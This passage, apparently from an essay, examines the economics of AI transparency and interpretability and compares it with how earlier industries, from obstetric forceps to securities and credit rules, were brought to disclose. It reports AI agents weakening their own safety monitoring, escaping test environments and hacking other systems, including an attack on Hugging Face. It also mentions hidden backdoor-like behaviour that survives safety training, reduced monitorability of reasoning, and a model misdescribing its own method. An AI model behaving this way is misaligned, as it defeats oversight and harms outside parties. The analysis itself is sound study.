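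OpenAI's openness brought it bad publicity, but so might the incidents themselves if someone else had revealed them. To find the cost of candour, one has to compare disclosure with the likely result of silence. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost customers and legal trouble. If the developer stays silent, there is a one-in-four chance that the incident will come out anyway, in which case it loses the $10 million plus a penalty for hiding it. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than $30 million. If the chance of discovery is four in five, a penalty of just $2.5 million is enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice. (The figures are invented.)

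By this reasoning, developers should be quicker to admit incidents that have outside victims. A company that finds an intruder in its systems will probably investigate and may trace the attack to the developer. If a model deceives its monitors inside the developer's data centre, only employees may know. Developers therefore have more reason to disclose such incidents when employees might talk to reporters. But OpenAI has also admitted incidents that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In October 2026 it described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

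Disclosure can also attract regulators. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Hacking someone else's computers is a good reason for an investigation however the authorities learn of it, so the plans do not show that the Commission was punishing the companies for honesty. But a rival that had similar incidents and did not disclose them might escape attention for longer. If regulators investigate only the companies that report problems, other companies will start to report fewer of them.

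The companies' general warnings have legal costs too. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the lawsuit cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The warnings may still have been advertising, since executives may not have expected these costs when they made them. Disclosing little didn't keep SpaceX's AI division out of the case. The division was formerly xAI, which shared last place in the index.

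The benefits of openness are harder to measure. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company earns trust by disclosing its practices, partly because this creates a record that others can later check. Outsiders may also notice weaknesses that the company has missed. IBM clearly believes that openness helps it sell to businesses. But the companies with the most famous chatbots became successful with middling transparency scores. Being more open might have increased their sales further, or it might have given their rivals useful information.

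Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently promised more openness. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying the company wants to "be extremely transparent", and Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie suggests that they start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, because they already know the figure and could release it at once. In the 2025 index, both companies scored zero on all nine questions about computing.

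Fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to withhold the total computing power used for a model, because the figure would be of little use to an injured customer's lawyer. Google says it withholds its own figure because rivals and attackers could combine it with other details to work out how Google builds its models. That argument is stronger against publishing a full technical description than against publishing one number, especially since outside researchers already estimate that number for many models.

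## Whether making models interpretable pays

A developer can publish its computing figures immediately, but it must pay for research before it can explain how its model reaches answers. Whether it benefits from that research depends partly on the kind of model it sells.

### A formula that fits on a card

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that companies often sell opaque models where simple ones would do. Rudin was writing about decisions such as bail and lending, which mostly rely on tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or income. On such data, a complicated model often predicts no better than a short list of rules or a points system that a clerk could apply by hand.

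One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Otherwise, they predict no arrest. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. But a court that has read the rules has no reason to keep paying for them. A company that charges for each prediction could therefore lose its profits if customers switched to a simple model, so it has little reason to look for one.

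Such a company might prefer to keep the complicated model and sell a second program that explains its decisions. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, customers could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the customer doesn't know which.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler methods in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), using the records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 65.4 percent of cases. A standard statistical formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right in 66.8 percent, and adding five more facts did not improve it. On a sample of 1,000 defendants,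 online workers who read a short description of each person averaged about 62 percent, and the majority opinion of 20 workers was right 67 percent of the time.

None of these methods did very well. About 55 percent of the defendants did not reoffend, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right that often. Complicated and simple models probably perform alike because a criminal record leaves out most of what matters, such as whether someone will find a job or move away from old friends, and so contains little extra information that only a complicated model could use.

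The makers of COMPAS replied that its risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid mentioned. If so, COMPAS may be a fairly simple formula whose commercial value depends more on secrecy than on complexity. A company can charge for a simple formula as long as customers can't see it, although a rival with enough scores might work it out.

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe a lending case in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition using data on thousands of people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would repay and then explain how it worked. Rudin's team found that simple and complicated methods differed in accuracy by less than 1 percent, a gap that could easily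 be due to chance. The team ignored the instructions and entered a model that people could follow from beginning to end. The judges chose another winner, but FICO did its own evaluation and gave the team a separate award.

Rudin designs interpretable models and so has a stake in the argument, but Dressel and Farid reached a similar result independently. There is less evidence about profits. The Public Safety Assessment, a points system for American bail decisions, uses nine published factors and is free for courts. A charitable foundation paid for its development, which is consistent with the idea that companies can't earn much from a formula anyone may copy. But a company could still charge for installing such a formula, training staff and checking that it works locally.

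### Why a chatbot is a different case

No known list of rules can hold a conversation or write a working computer program. Language contains far more patterns than a criminal record does, and a model with billions of adjustable numbers can keep learning more of them.

Rudin's argument about profits therefore doesn't apply directly to language models. If someone finds an interpretable equivalent of a risk score, the score's owner faces a free competitor. But a customer who learns how Claude adds two numbers still needs Claude to write a report, and a rival that reads about Claude's arithmetic still has to train its own model.

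The argument does apply when a customer uses a language model for a narrow decision. Suppose a bank pays for a chatbot to score loan applications. A points system might score them equally well for almost nothing, and the bank would need the chatbot only to turn applicants' letters into table entries. A developer that charges by the amount of text has no financial reason to point this out.

### Looking inside a large model

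Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a model represent and which of them cause a particular answer. One common method starts with the list of numbers that the model produces at some point while it processes a word. Researchers train a second, simpler network to rebuild this list, *x*, from a large dictionary of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total of the strengths, so the network learns to use only a few features at a time. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and guess what it represents. To test the guess, they strengthen or weaken the feature while the model runs and see whether the model's answers change as expected.

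Anthropic applied this method to one of its Claude models in 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers made it much stronger than normal, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The features missed up to 35 percent of the variation in the original numbers.

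Such dictionaries are expensive to train, and a cheaper tool sometimes works better. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that the dictionaries' features were worse at recognising harmful requests than probes, which are simple formulas that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one thing in a model's internal numbers. The team then made research on the dictionaries a lower priority.

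Findings from late 2026 could lower the cost of making models interpretable. If Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are right that individual neurons are mostly readable, researchers can do much of this work without first training a dictionary. Critics dispute the findings, but they have attracted at least one possible buyer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in the research during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer.

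### Finding faults and fixing them

A developer whose chatbot behaves badly usually changes the training and checks whether the behaviour improves, often without knowing what caused the problem. Interpretability could reduce this trial and error. In September 2026 the non-profit research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the other improvements from the same training. It could do this because Ai2 makes everything from the relevant stage of training public, which the largest developers do not.

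Interpretability may also give a developer more direct control over a model. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved how often a language model made things up by using what it had learned about the model's internals during training. The figure comes from an announcement to investors and customers, and its importance depends on the starting rate. Reducing invented answers from 20 percent to 10 would matter much more to most customers than reducing them from 0.2 percent to 0.1.

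Developers seem to want interpretability tools most after something has gone wrong. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. The talks suggest that OpenAI expected an explanation to be worth money, though it might have been worth more before the breaches.

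### What buyers want explained

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei expected interpretability to give the greatest commercial advantage in industries that pay extra for explanations. His goal was for it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately put a fault into a model, and several of the teams that looked for it found it, some using interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find.

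Others in the industry describe a similar demand. VentureBeat gives the example of a bank that has to explain to a customer why it refused a loan. The consultancy Deloitte warns that companies that can't interpret a model will be unable to check its output properly or explain its failures, and will therefore use it less widely. Deloitte sells advice on such problems, so it gains if companies take them seriously. Interpretability research also may not give the bank what it needs. A borrower can understand or challenge a reason such as "your debts are too high for your income", but not a list of active features. Rudin's points system may be a better product for the bank.

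*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups rated all 13 kinds of transparency highly, with averages between about 4 and 4.75 out of 5. Respondents could give high ratings without choosing between the kinds, so their choices when limited to three are more informative.

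Survey participants picked three kinds of information they would want for an everyday question to a chatbot, and again for a decision about which AI model to buy. For the purchase, 77 percent included at least one item about the rules and oversight behind the model, such as independent audits or information about training data, compared with 56 percent for the everyday question. The share who wanted to know the model's limits rose from 15 to 38 percent. People apparently want to know more about a model when they are choosing one to buy than when they are using one. But the survey didn't measure what they would pay, and most of them came from an online recruitment service rather than from purchasing departments.

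Sources, plain-language explanations and confidence scores were popular in every scenario. A developer can provide some of these without understanding its model any better, by attaching links to an answer or asking the chatbot to explain itself. The chatbot's explanation may be false, as when Claude wrongly said it did arithmetic by the method taught in schools, but customers can't easily tell.

Explanations are therefore credence goods too. If buyers can't tell a true explanation from a plausible one, they won't pay more for the true one, so a developer that spent years working out what happens inside its model may earn no more than one whose chatbot sounds convincing. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, points to research suggesting that companies may design explanations to satisfy users rather than to be accurate. Expert buyers or regulators could restore the reward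 for accuracy by testing explanations against a model's behaviour.

### A company that sells explanations

Goodfire is a good test of whether interpretability can be a business, because it sells little else. It offers companies tools for examining, changing and monitoring their models. It also looks for scientific knowledge inside models, and says it found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining one trained on biological data. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group.

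Investors think interpretability is a valuable business. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in that $50 million round, and Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reports that OpenAI then explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

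These sums reflect what investors and one large developer expect, not actual sales, and those expectations could be wrong. Better evidence for Amodei's claim would be a bank paying more for a model because it came with Goodfire's analysis. OpenAI might also have valued Goodfire mostly for its researchers. And Goodfire benefits from some opacity, since companies would need its tools less if their models were already easy to understand.

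OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine the company's models. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor training, find faults and make models behave as intended. OpenAI said the results are primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That is some evidence that interpretability pays, because a company that hires a contractor usually expects something useful in return.

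### Research that helps rivals

A developer that publishes its interpretability research pays for something that its competitors can use. Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs $60 million and would save each of five developers $20 million in debugging. Together they would save $100 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would save only $20 million and lose $40 million overall. Each might therefore wait for another to pay.

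Keeping the results secret solves this only if secrecy also brings in $40 million from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. Amodei's plan for a unique advantage seems to require at least some secrecy, yet Fortune (2025) reports that he openly shares Anthropic's safety research, including its interpretability work. Anthropic can do both to some extent by publishing a method while keeping its detailed maps of Claude and the skill of the people who made them. Publishing may also help it hire researchers, who like to show their work. But publishing a more useful method leaves Anthropic with less of an advantage.

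### What researchers write down

Interpretability can also create evidence against a developer that wouldn't exist if the developer had never looked inside its model. For example, a team might find a feature that makes a chatbot recommend dangerous doses of a medicine, and report it in a memo. If a patient is later harmed, the patient's lawyer can ask for the memo and argue that the developer knew about the danger.

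American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Courts rarely protect a company's research findings from before the accident in a similar way. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to study only the problems it is prepared to fix.

However, ignorance becomes a weaker defence as interpretability tools improve. Once ordinary developers can detect a fault like this for a few thousand dollars, a court may regard failing to look as careless. Research can also help a developer in court by showing that the developer searched for dangers and acted on what it found. Fear of producing evidence against themselves is a plausible reason for developers to avoid interpretability research, but I know of no documented case in which a developer cancelled such research for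 that reason.

### Better performance, less visible reasoning

Readability sometimes conflicts with performance. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which performed better than its predecessor but wrote out less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed Astra's lower monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch, along with test results showing that it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI said it had not intended the model to write out less of its reasoning.

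The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed the change to a technique that had also improved the model's performance. OpenAI disputes this. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited the technique so that the reasoning would stay readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) also expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

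Chivers (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* that a model that has to put its intermediate steps into English may work more slowly than one that can use a denser code of its own. Kahn adds that the disputed technique can save computing power at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Customers notice a lower bill within a month, but unless something goes wrong, they may never notice that the developer can no longer follow some of the model's reasoning.

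A developer that gives up readable reasoning saves money every day but will find incidents harder to investigate. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An expert whom Kahn interviewed said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened.

Competition can push a developer to make this exchange even if it would rather not. Some of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against such a race, and that in a 2025 paper he and his coauthors asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning.

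### Hostility and underinvestment

Rudin's argument implies that if a simple formula could replace a company's secret risk score, the company would be hostile to interpretability and would refuse to understand its model better even if the knowledge were free. The evidence suggests that developers of language models would welcome such knowledge but underinvest in it, spending less than would be best for everyone their models affect.

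A developer hostile to interpretability would have had little reason to invite Goodfire in, let alone consider paying billions for it, and could have said much less about Astra than OpenAI did. Anthropic publishes its research and has invested in Goodfire. These examples come from two companies that discuss interpretability openly, so they are weaker evidence about developers that publish almost nothing.

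The signs of underinvestment are less direct. In his essay, Amodei urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability, though he has an interest in presenting his own company as the leader. OpenAI was already dealing with security breaches when it held talks with Goodfire. Developers don't routinely publish how much they spend on interpretability or how many people work on it, so outsiders can't measure the shortfall. As a rough comparison, Goodfire's two funding rounds total $200 million, while Moller notes that forecasters widely expect training a single leading model to cost billions. But Google DeepMind's disappointing results with feature dictionaries suggest that more money doesn't guarantee more understanding.

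Developers may also want to understand their models without letting outsiders do so. A developer that keeps its findings private gets most of the benefits of interpretability without helping its rivals, since debugging requires only that its own engineers understand the model. This would explain why a company can fund interpretability research and still hide its models' reasoning from customers. Outsiders gain little from research that stays private. Moller cites a report on outside researchers who gave up questions that required access to a model's internals and studied only its outputs.

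### Research as publicity

Moller argues that published interpretability research also works as publicity. When Anthropic posted a study of how one of its Claude models represents emotions, the top of the page had a "Try Claude" button. Moller's main concern is that finding a mechanism inside a model also suggests that the model is controllable and that the company that found it deserves trust. Readers may accept these suggestions because the finding impresses them.

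Research on dangers can have the same effect. Anthropic showed that a model can retain hidden bad behaviour through ordinary safety training, and later published a way to detect such behaviour from the model's internals. Moller observes that this sequence makes the people with access to those internals seem indispensable. But a sensible research programme would also proceed this way, and Moller accepts that this does not disprove the science.

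If reassuring results advertise the model and alarming ones advertise the company's skill at diagnosis, no result could count against the charge that the company only wants publicity. The charge can be tested if it predicts how the company will act. A company that wanted only publicity would pay for attractive studies but ignore them when deciding whether to release a model, and it would have little reason to pay for dull internal work that nobody outside will hear about. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire doesn't fit that description well, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

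Publicity may still influence which results a company publishes and how it describes them. Moller, who has started a publication about who gets to explain AI, recommends asking what a study demonstrates and what kind of access made it possible. Access matters most for checking a study's findings. An outsider could check a finding by Tigges and colleagues on 23 other models because their weights were public. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same kind of check on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

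## How earlier industries were brought to disclose

Like Anthropic, surgeons, drug makers, locksmiths and public companies have decided who may check what they sell. All of them have kept outsiders from looking inside, and most disclose far more today, usually only after someone made secrecy less profitable. But most histories cover industries that changed, so cases where secrecy survived or disclosure did harm deserve as much attention.

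### A family's forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in London, profited for more than a century from keeping the obstetric forceps secret. Early in the seventeenth century, one of them invented the instrument, a pair of curved blades that can draw out a baby when labour has stalled. By one account, two people carried it into the house in a large gilded box, and the Chamberlens blindfolded the mother so that she couldn't see it.

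The family also tried to sell the secret outright. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* says that a petition to the House of Commons, found with the instruments in a hidden closet in an Essex manor house, hinted that the family would disclose its method for a sum of money. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to find a buyer. Buyers couldn't judge the method without seeing it and wouldn't need to pay once they had, so he offered a demonstration. Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past* describes how Chamberlen tried to deliver a patient deformed by rickets and fatally ruptured her uterus. He went home without a sale and later made a fortune in practice.

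The secrecy ended as other practitioners began to use similar instruments, without any law or professional body forcing disclosure. In 1733 the English surgeon Edmund Chapman published what he had been able to find out about the method. The family could no longer sell the secret once knowledge of the instrument became general, a change that White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, dates to Chapman and a contemporary named Giffard.

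Nobody can count the women and children who died while the family kept its secret. In 1869, *The Forceps* reported that deaths of mothers at a Dublin hospital had fallen steadily as its doctors used forceps earlier and more often. In the most recent years it covered, they used them in about one birth in 26. But the hospital may have improved in other ways over the same period.

### Secret remedies

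American makers of secret remedies had a much larger market. *Secret Remedies and Branded Products* (1908), part of a British series, cites an estimate of more than 30,000 proprietary medicines and 120 million packages sold a year, more than one package for every American. Buyers couldn't tell whether a bottle contained opium, alcohol or nothing useful, and a tonic with enough alcohol makes many people feel better whatever their illness.

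The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, forbade doctors to dispense secret remedies. The ban did the makers little harm, because many doctors prescribed the products anyway and medical journals advertised them. In 1905 the association created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Simmons (1905), who edited the association's journal, explained in *Letter from Chicago* that the council would judge remedies whether or not their makers wanted to advertise, and would list the approved ones in a book for physicians. A maker that refused to reveal its active ingredients now risked being left out of the book and barred from advertising in the journal.

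Makers with nothing to conceal welcomed the council, according to *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905). The same article complained that very few medical journals had mentioned the council's report on compounds of acetanilide, a risky painkiller. Many of these journals depended on advertising. A hostile writer in *Proprietary Medicines* (1905) pointed out that the association's own journal had carried such advertisements until a year or so earlier, and had dropped them once subscriptions alone could support it. The writer meant this as an insult, but it suggests that an organization can police an industry more easily when it can afford to refuse the industry's money. When the association asked other journals to stop running such advertisements, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) called the request unreasonable and predicted that few would comply.

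The council did not make every formula public. *After All, What?!* (1910) observed that many advertisements in the association's journal still gave no idea what the products contained, so a doctor had to trust the association's chemists instead of the maker.

In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which required medicine labels to state the amounts of certain substances, including alcohol, opium, cocaine and acetanilide. Makers could keep other ingredients secret, and they could avoid an embarrassing label by removing the listed substances. The historian David Musto cites an estimate that sales of medicines containing such drugs fell by about a third within a few years. The estimate is rough and doesn't show how much of the fall came from customers reading labels and how much from makers removing the drugs, though either would have protected people.

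British doctors attacked secret remedies just as fiercely, and in 1909 their association published chemical analyses of many of them. A parliamentary committee recommended reform in August 1914, as war broke out, but Parliament didn't make manufacturers disclose what was in their medicines until 1941. The business continued for three decades after the analyses were published because no law required disclosure and the doctors didn't control the newspapers where the makers advertised. The government also collected a stamp duty on the products.

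### Locks and ciphers

Lockmakers had a more respectable reason for secrecy, since burglars might learn from any discussion of a lock's faults. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American who had come to London to sell his employer's locks at the Great Exhibition, opened a famous lock by the English firm Chubb in less than half an hour. He then took on a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its shop window for about sixty years, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. He opened it after some 51 hours of work spread over 16 days and received the 200 guineas.

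A book based on Hobbs's papers argued that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than anyone could teach them, so only honest customers would learn anything new. Hobbs was advertising a rival product, but he did open the locks. Chubb improved its design, and Hobbs went on to manufacture locks in London. No figures show whether burglaries became rarer or more common.

The Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs applied similar reasoning to military codes in 1883. A cipher scrambles a message using a method and a key, which is secret information that only the sender and receiver share. Kerckhoffs argued that the method should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An army can issue a new key overnight, but replacing a method that thousands of soldiers have learned may take years. His principle still allows secrecy, but limits it to the key because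 that is the easiest part to replace.

The US government did not follow this fully when it adopted a standard cipher in 1977. IBM had designed the cipher with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and neither would explain some of the design choices, so people suspected a hidden weakness. In the 1990s, people learned that those choices had made the cipher stronger.

The US standards agency NIST held an open contest to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs in full and agree to give up royalties if they won. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998, and the entrants, who had an incentive to find faults in their rivals' work, spent two years attacking them. Researchers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry during the conference at which the company presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians. A study for NIST later valued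 the benefits of AES at $250 billion or more over about twenty years, but those benefits come from having a good common standard, and a good cipher chosen in secret might have produced many of them.

Cryptographers still attack AES in public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher and another that significantly weakens a newer digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use.

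After the contest, cryptographers treated a secret algorithm as a warning sign, but some buyers, such as transport authorities, took much longer to do so. The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold more than a billion MIFARE Classic chips, which used a secret cipher and which many cities put in their public transport cards. Researchers reconstructed the cipher around 2008 and found it weak. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop one group from publishing, but the judge refused, reasoning that any damage would come from faults in the chip rather than from an article about them.

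### The unexplained seeds

Opacity about another American standard damaged the credibility of its source, although nothing was being hidden. Much of the web relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses standard mathematical curves to prove, for example, that a website is genuine. Each of the US curves published in 2000 starts from a seed, a long number that a fixed procedure turns into part of the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them.

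If the NSA had known of a rare kind of weak curve, it could in theory have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that people had grounds for suspicion because the agency had put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke phrase. According to Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds to show that they were harmless, but he had forgotten the phrase.

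In 2023 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for working out how the NSA had produced the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude worked out that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, rather than a phrase. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds.

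The discovery clears the NSA because starting from a clock time would have given the agency too few options to cheat in the way critics had proposed. Even if it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 usable seeds, it would have had about a billion options. The proposed method needed 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. About half of the seeds that the procedure yields never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why, but assuming a choice of 16 seeds allows generously for that.

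Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt gradually reduces trust, and Valsorda says the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems. But the curves stayed in very wide use, as Valsorda pointed out when he announced the reward, and practitioners had no serious concerns even before the answer came. Valsorda now recommends them over their best-known rival, partly because of other improvements. The speculation mostly damaged the reputations of the NSA and the standard among people who couldn't assess the mathematics. The NSA had apparently gained nothing from its silence, since its staff had lost track of what they did. An honest AI developer that keeps poor records could suffer similar damage, also without gaining anything.

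### Company accounts

Before 1934, American companies could sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange while revealing little about their business. In *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* (Sommer, 1973), a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cites figures showing that 38 percent of companies listed on the exchange had not disclosed their sales and 54 percent had not disclosed the cost of the goods they sold. Insiders could trade on what they knew, and rivals couldn't see which lines of business were profitable. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required companies to publish such figures and created the SEC to enforce this.

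In the 1960s, economists began to ask whether investors had gained anything from the reform. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared large new share issues from before and after the reform, measuring each against the market average. After one year, investors in new shares from 1923 to 1928 had 81.9 percent of what the market average would have given them, and investors in new shares from 1949 to 1955 had 81.6 percent. After three years, the figures were 56.2 percent and 72.6 percent. Stigler attributed this larger difference mainly to the shares issued in 1928, just before the Great Depression.

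The results of new issues also varied much less after the reform. Stigler suspected that the SEC's rules had kept young companies out. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 issues of ordinary shares from 1923 to 1927, compared with 6 of 26 from 1949 to 1954. If he was right, the rules protected investors partly by removing risky choices rather than by informing people about them.

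In 1973 George Benston compared companies that had already disclosed their sales before 1934 with those that the law forced to start. He found no sign that the change had affected their share prices. Sommer replied that Benston had looked at only one report, one exchange and one year, and that a duty to disclose often influences companies before they file anything. Lawyers often saw companies abandon a doubtful deal with an insider when they learned that they would have to disclose it in a filing. Sommer was defending the agency that employed him, and he admitted that the number of frauds prevented this way can't be measured.

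More recent research measures something narrower and gets a clearer answer. Binz and Graham, in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, found that share prices at companies that had hidden their sales reacted more than twice as strongly to a given piece of news about profits after the 1934 law as before it. The reaction hardly changed at companies that had disclosed their sales all along, so investors apparently found the new figures more informative. *Financial Reporting Effects of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act* found that similar companies' accounts also became more alike. It also found that news from leading companies became more informative about others in the same industry, though none of these findings shows that investors became richer.

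The best-known evidence that they did comes from 1964, when Congress extended the rules to larger companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) estimated that between when the new rules were proposed and when they took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than shares in comparable listed companies, which faced no new requirements. Shares in the most affected companies also rose about 3.5 percent around the time the companies announced that they had begun to comply.

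Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) dispute this in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?* They found that most of these companies had already been giving investors financial information, so the law changed less than it seemed to. They also found no difference before and after 1964 in how share prices reacted when companies moved to the New York Stock Exchange, where the rules already applied. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, nevertheless concluded in 2024 that extending SEC oversight to these markets had proved right.

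If Greenstone and his colleagues are right that disclosure raised share prices, it is puzzling that companies didn't disclose voluntarily. Their explanation is that disclosure makes managers pay more attention to shareholders, and the researchers could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders. The people who decide what a company reveals don't always benefit from revealing it. An AI developer's investors might likewise prefer more openness than its executives do.

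### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders once did not have to tell applicants why they refused them credit. This spared lenders arguments with applicants and made discrimination hard to detect. Congress banned discrimination in lending in 1974 and soon afterwards required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or at least to tell applicants that they could ask for the reasons. Under the implementing regulation, a lender may not simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

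The duty is easy to meet with a points system. Suppose an applicant needs 70 points out of 100 and gets 30 of 40 for income, 28 of 35 for repayment history and 5 of 25 for time in the current job, for a total of 63. The lender can see that the applicant lost the most points for time in the job and can put "short time in job" in the letter. A lender with a more complicated model has to rely on the kind of add-on explanation that Rudin criticised. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from the rule.

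It is hard to say how much the duty helped keep scoring simple, because points systems were also cheap and easy to run by hand. The duty also did not make the formulas public. Companies that calculate credit scores supply reasons with the scores but still keep their exact methods secret.

The duty to give reasons still applied in early December 2026, but the government had weakened other parts of the same regulation. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* lists the changes that took effect on July 21, which concern lending policies that look neutral but hurt some groups more than others, lenders who discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC, a consumer law centre, criticises the changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It also represents two organisations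 that are challenging them in court, and it published Rouzer's (2026) report on the case, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

A refused applicant can check a reason such as "short time in job" but needs data on many refusals to tell whether the lender's policy works against a whole group. In a separate rule, the CFPB dropped the reasons for denial from what lenders must report about small-business loans, according to the consultancy KPMG.

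A refused borrower's rights also depend on details that few borrowers would know. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that if a lender considered a borrower's rent payment history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. From January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks to show customers the data that AI used to turn them down (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

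### Trials that disappeared

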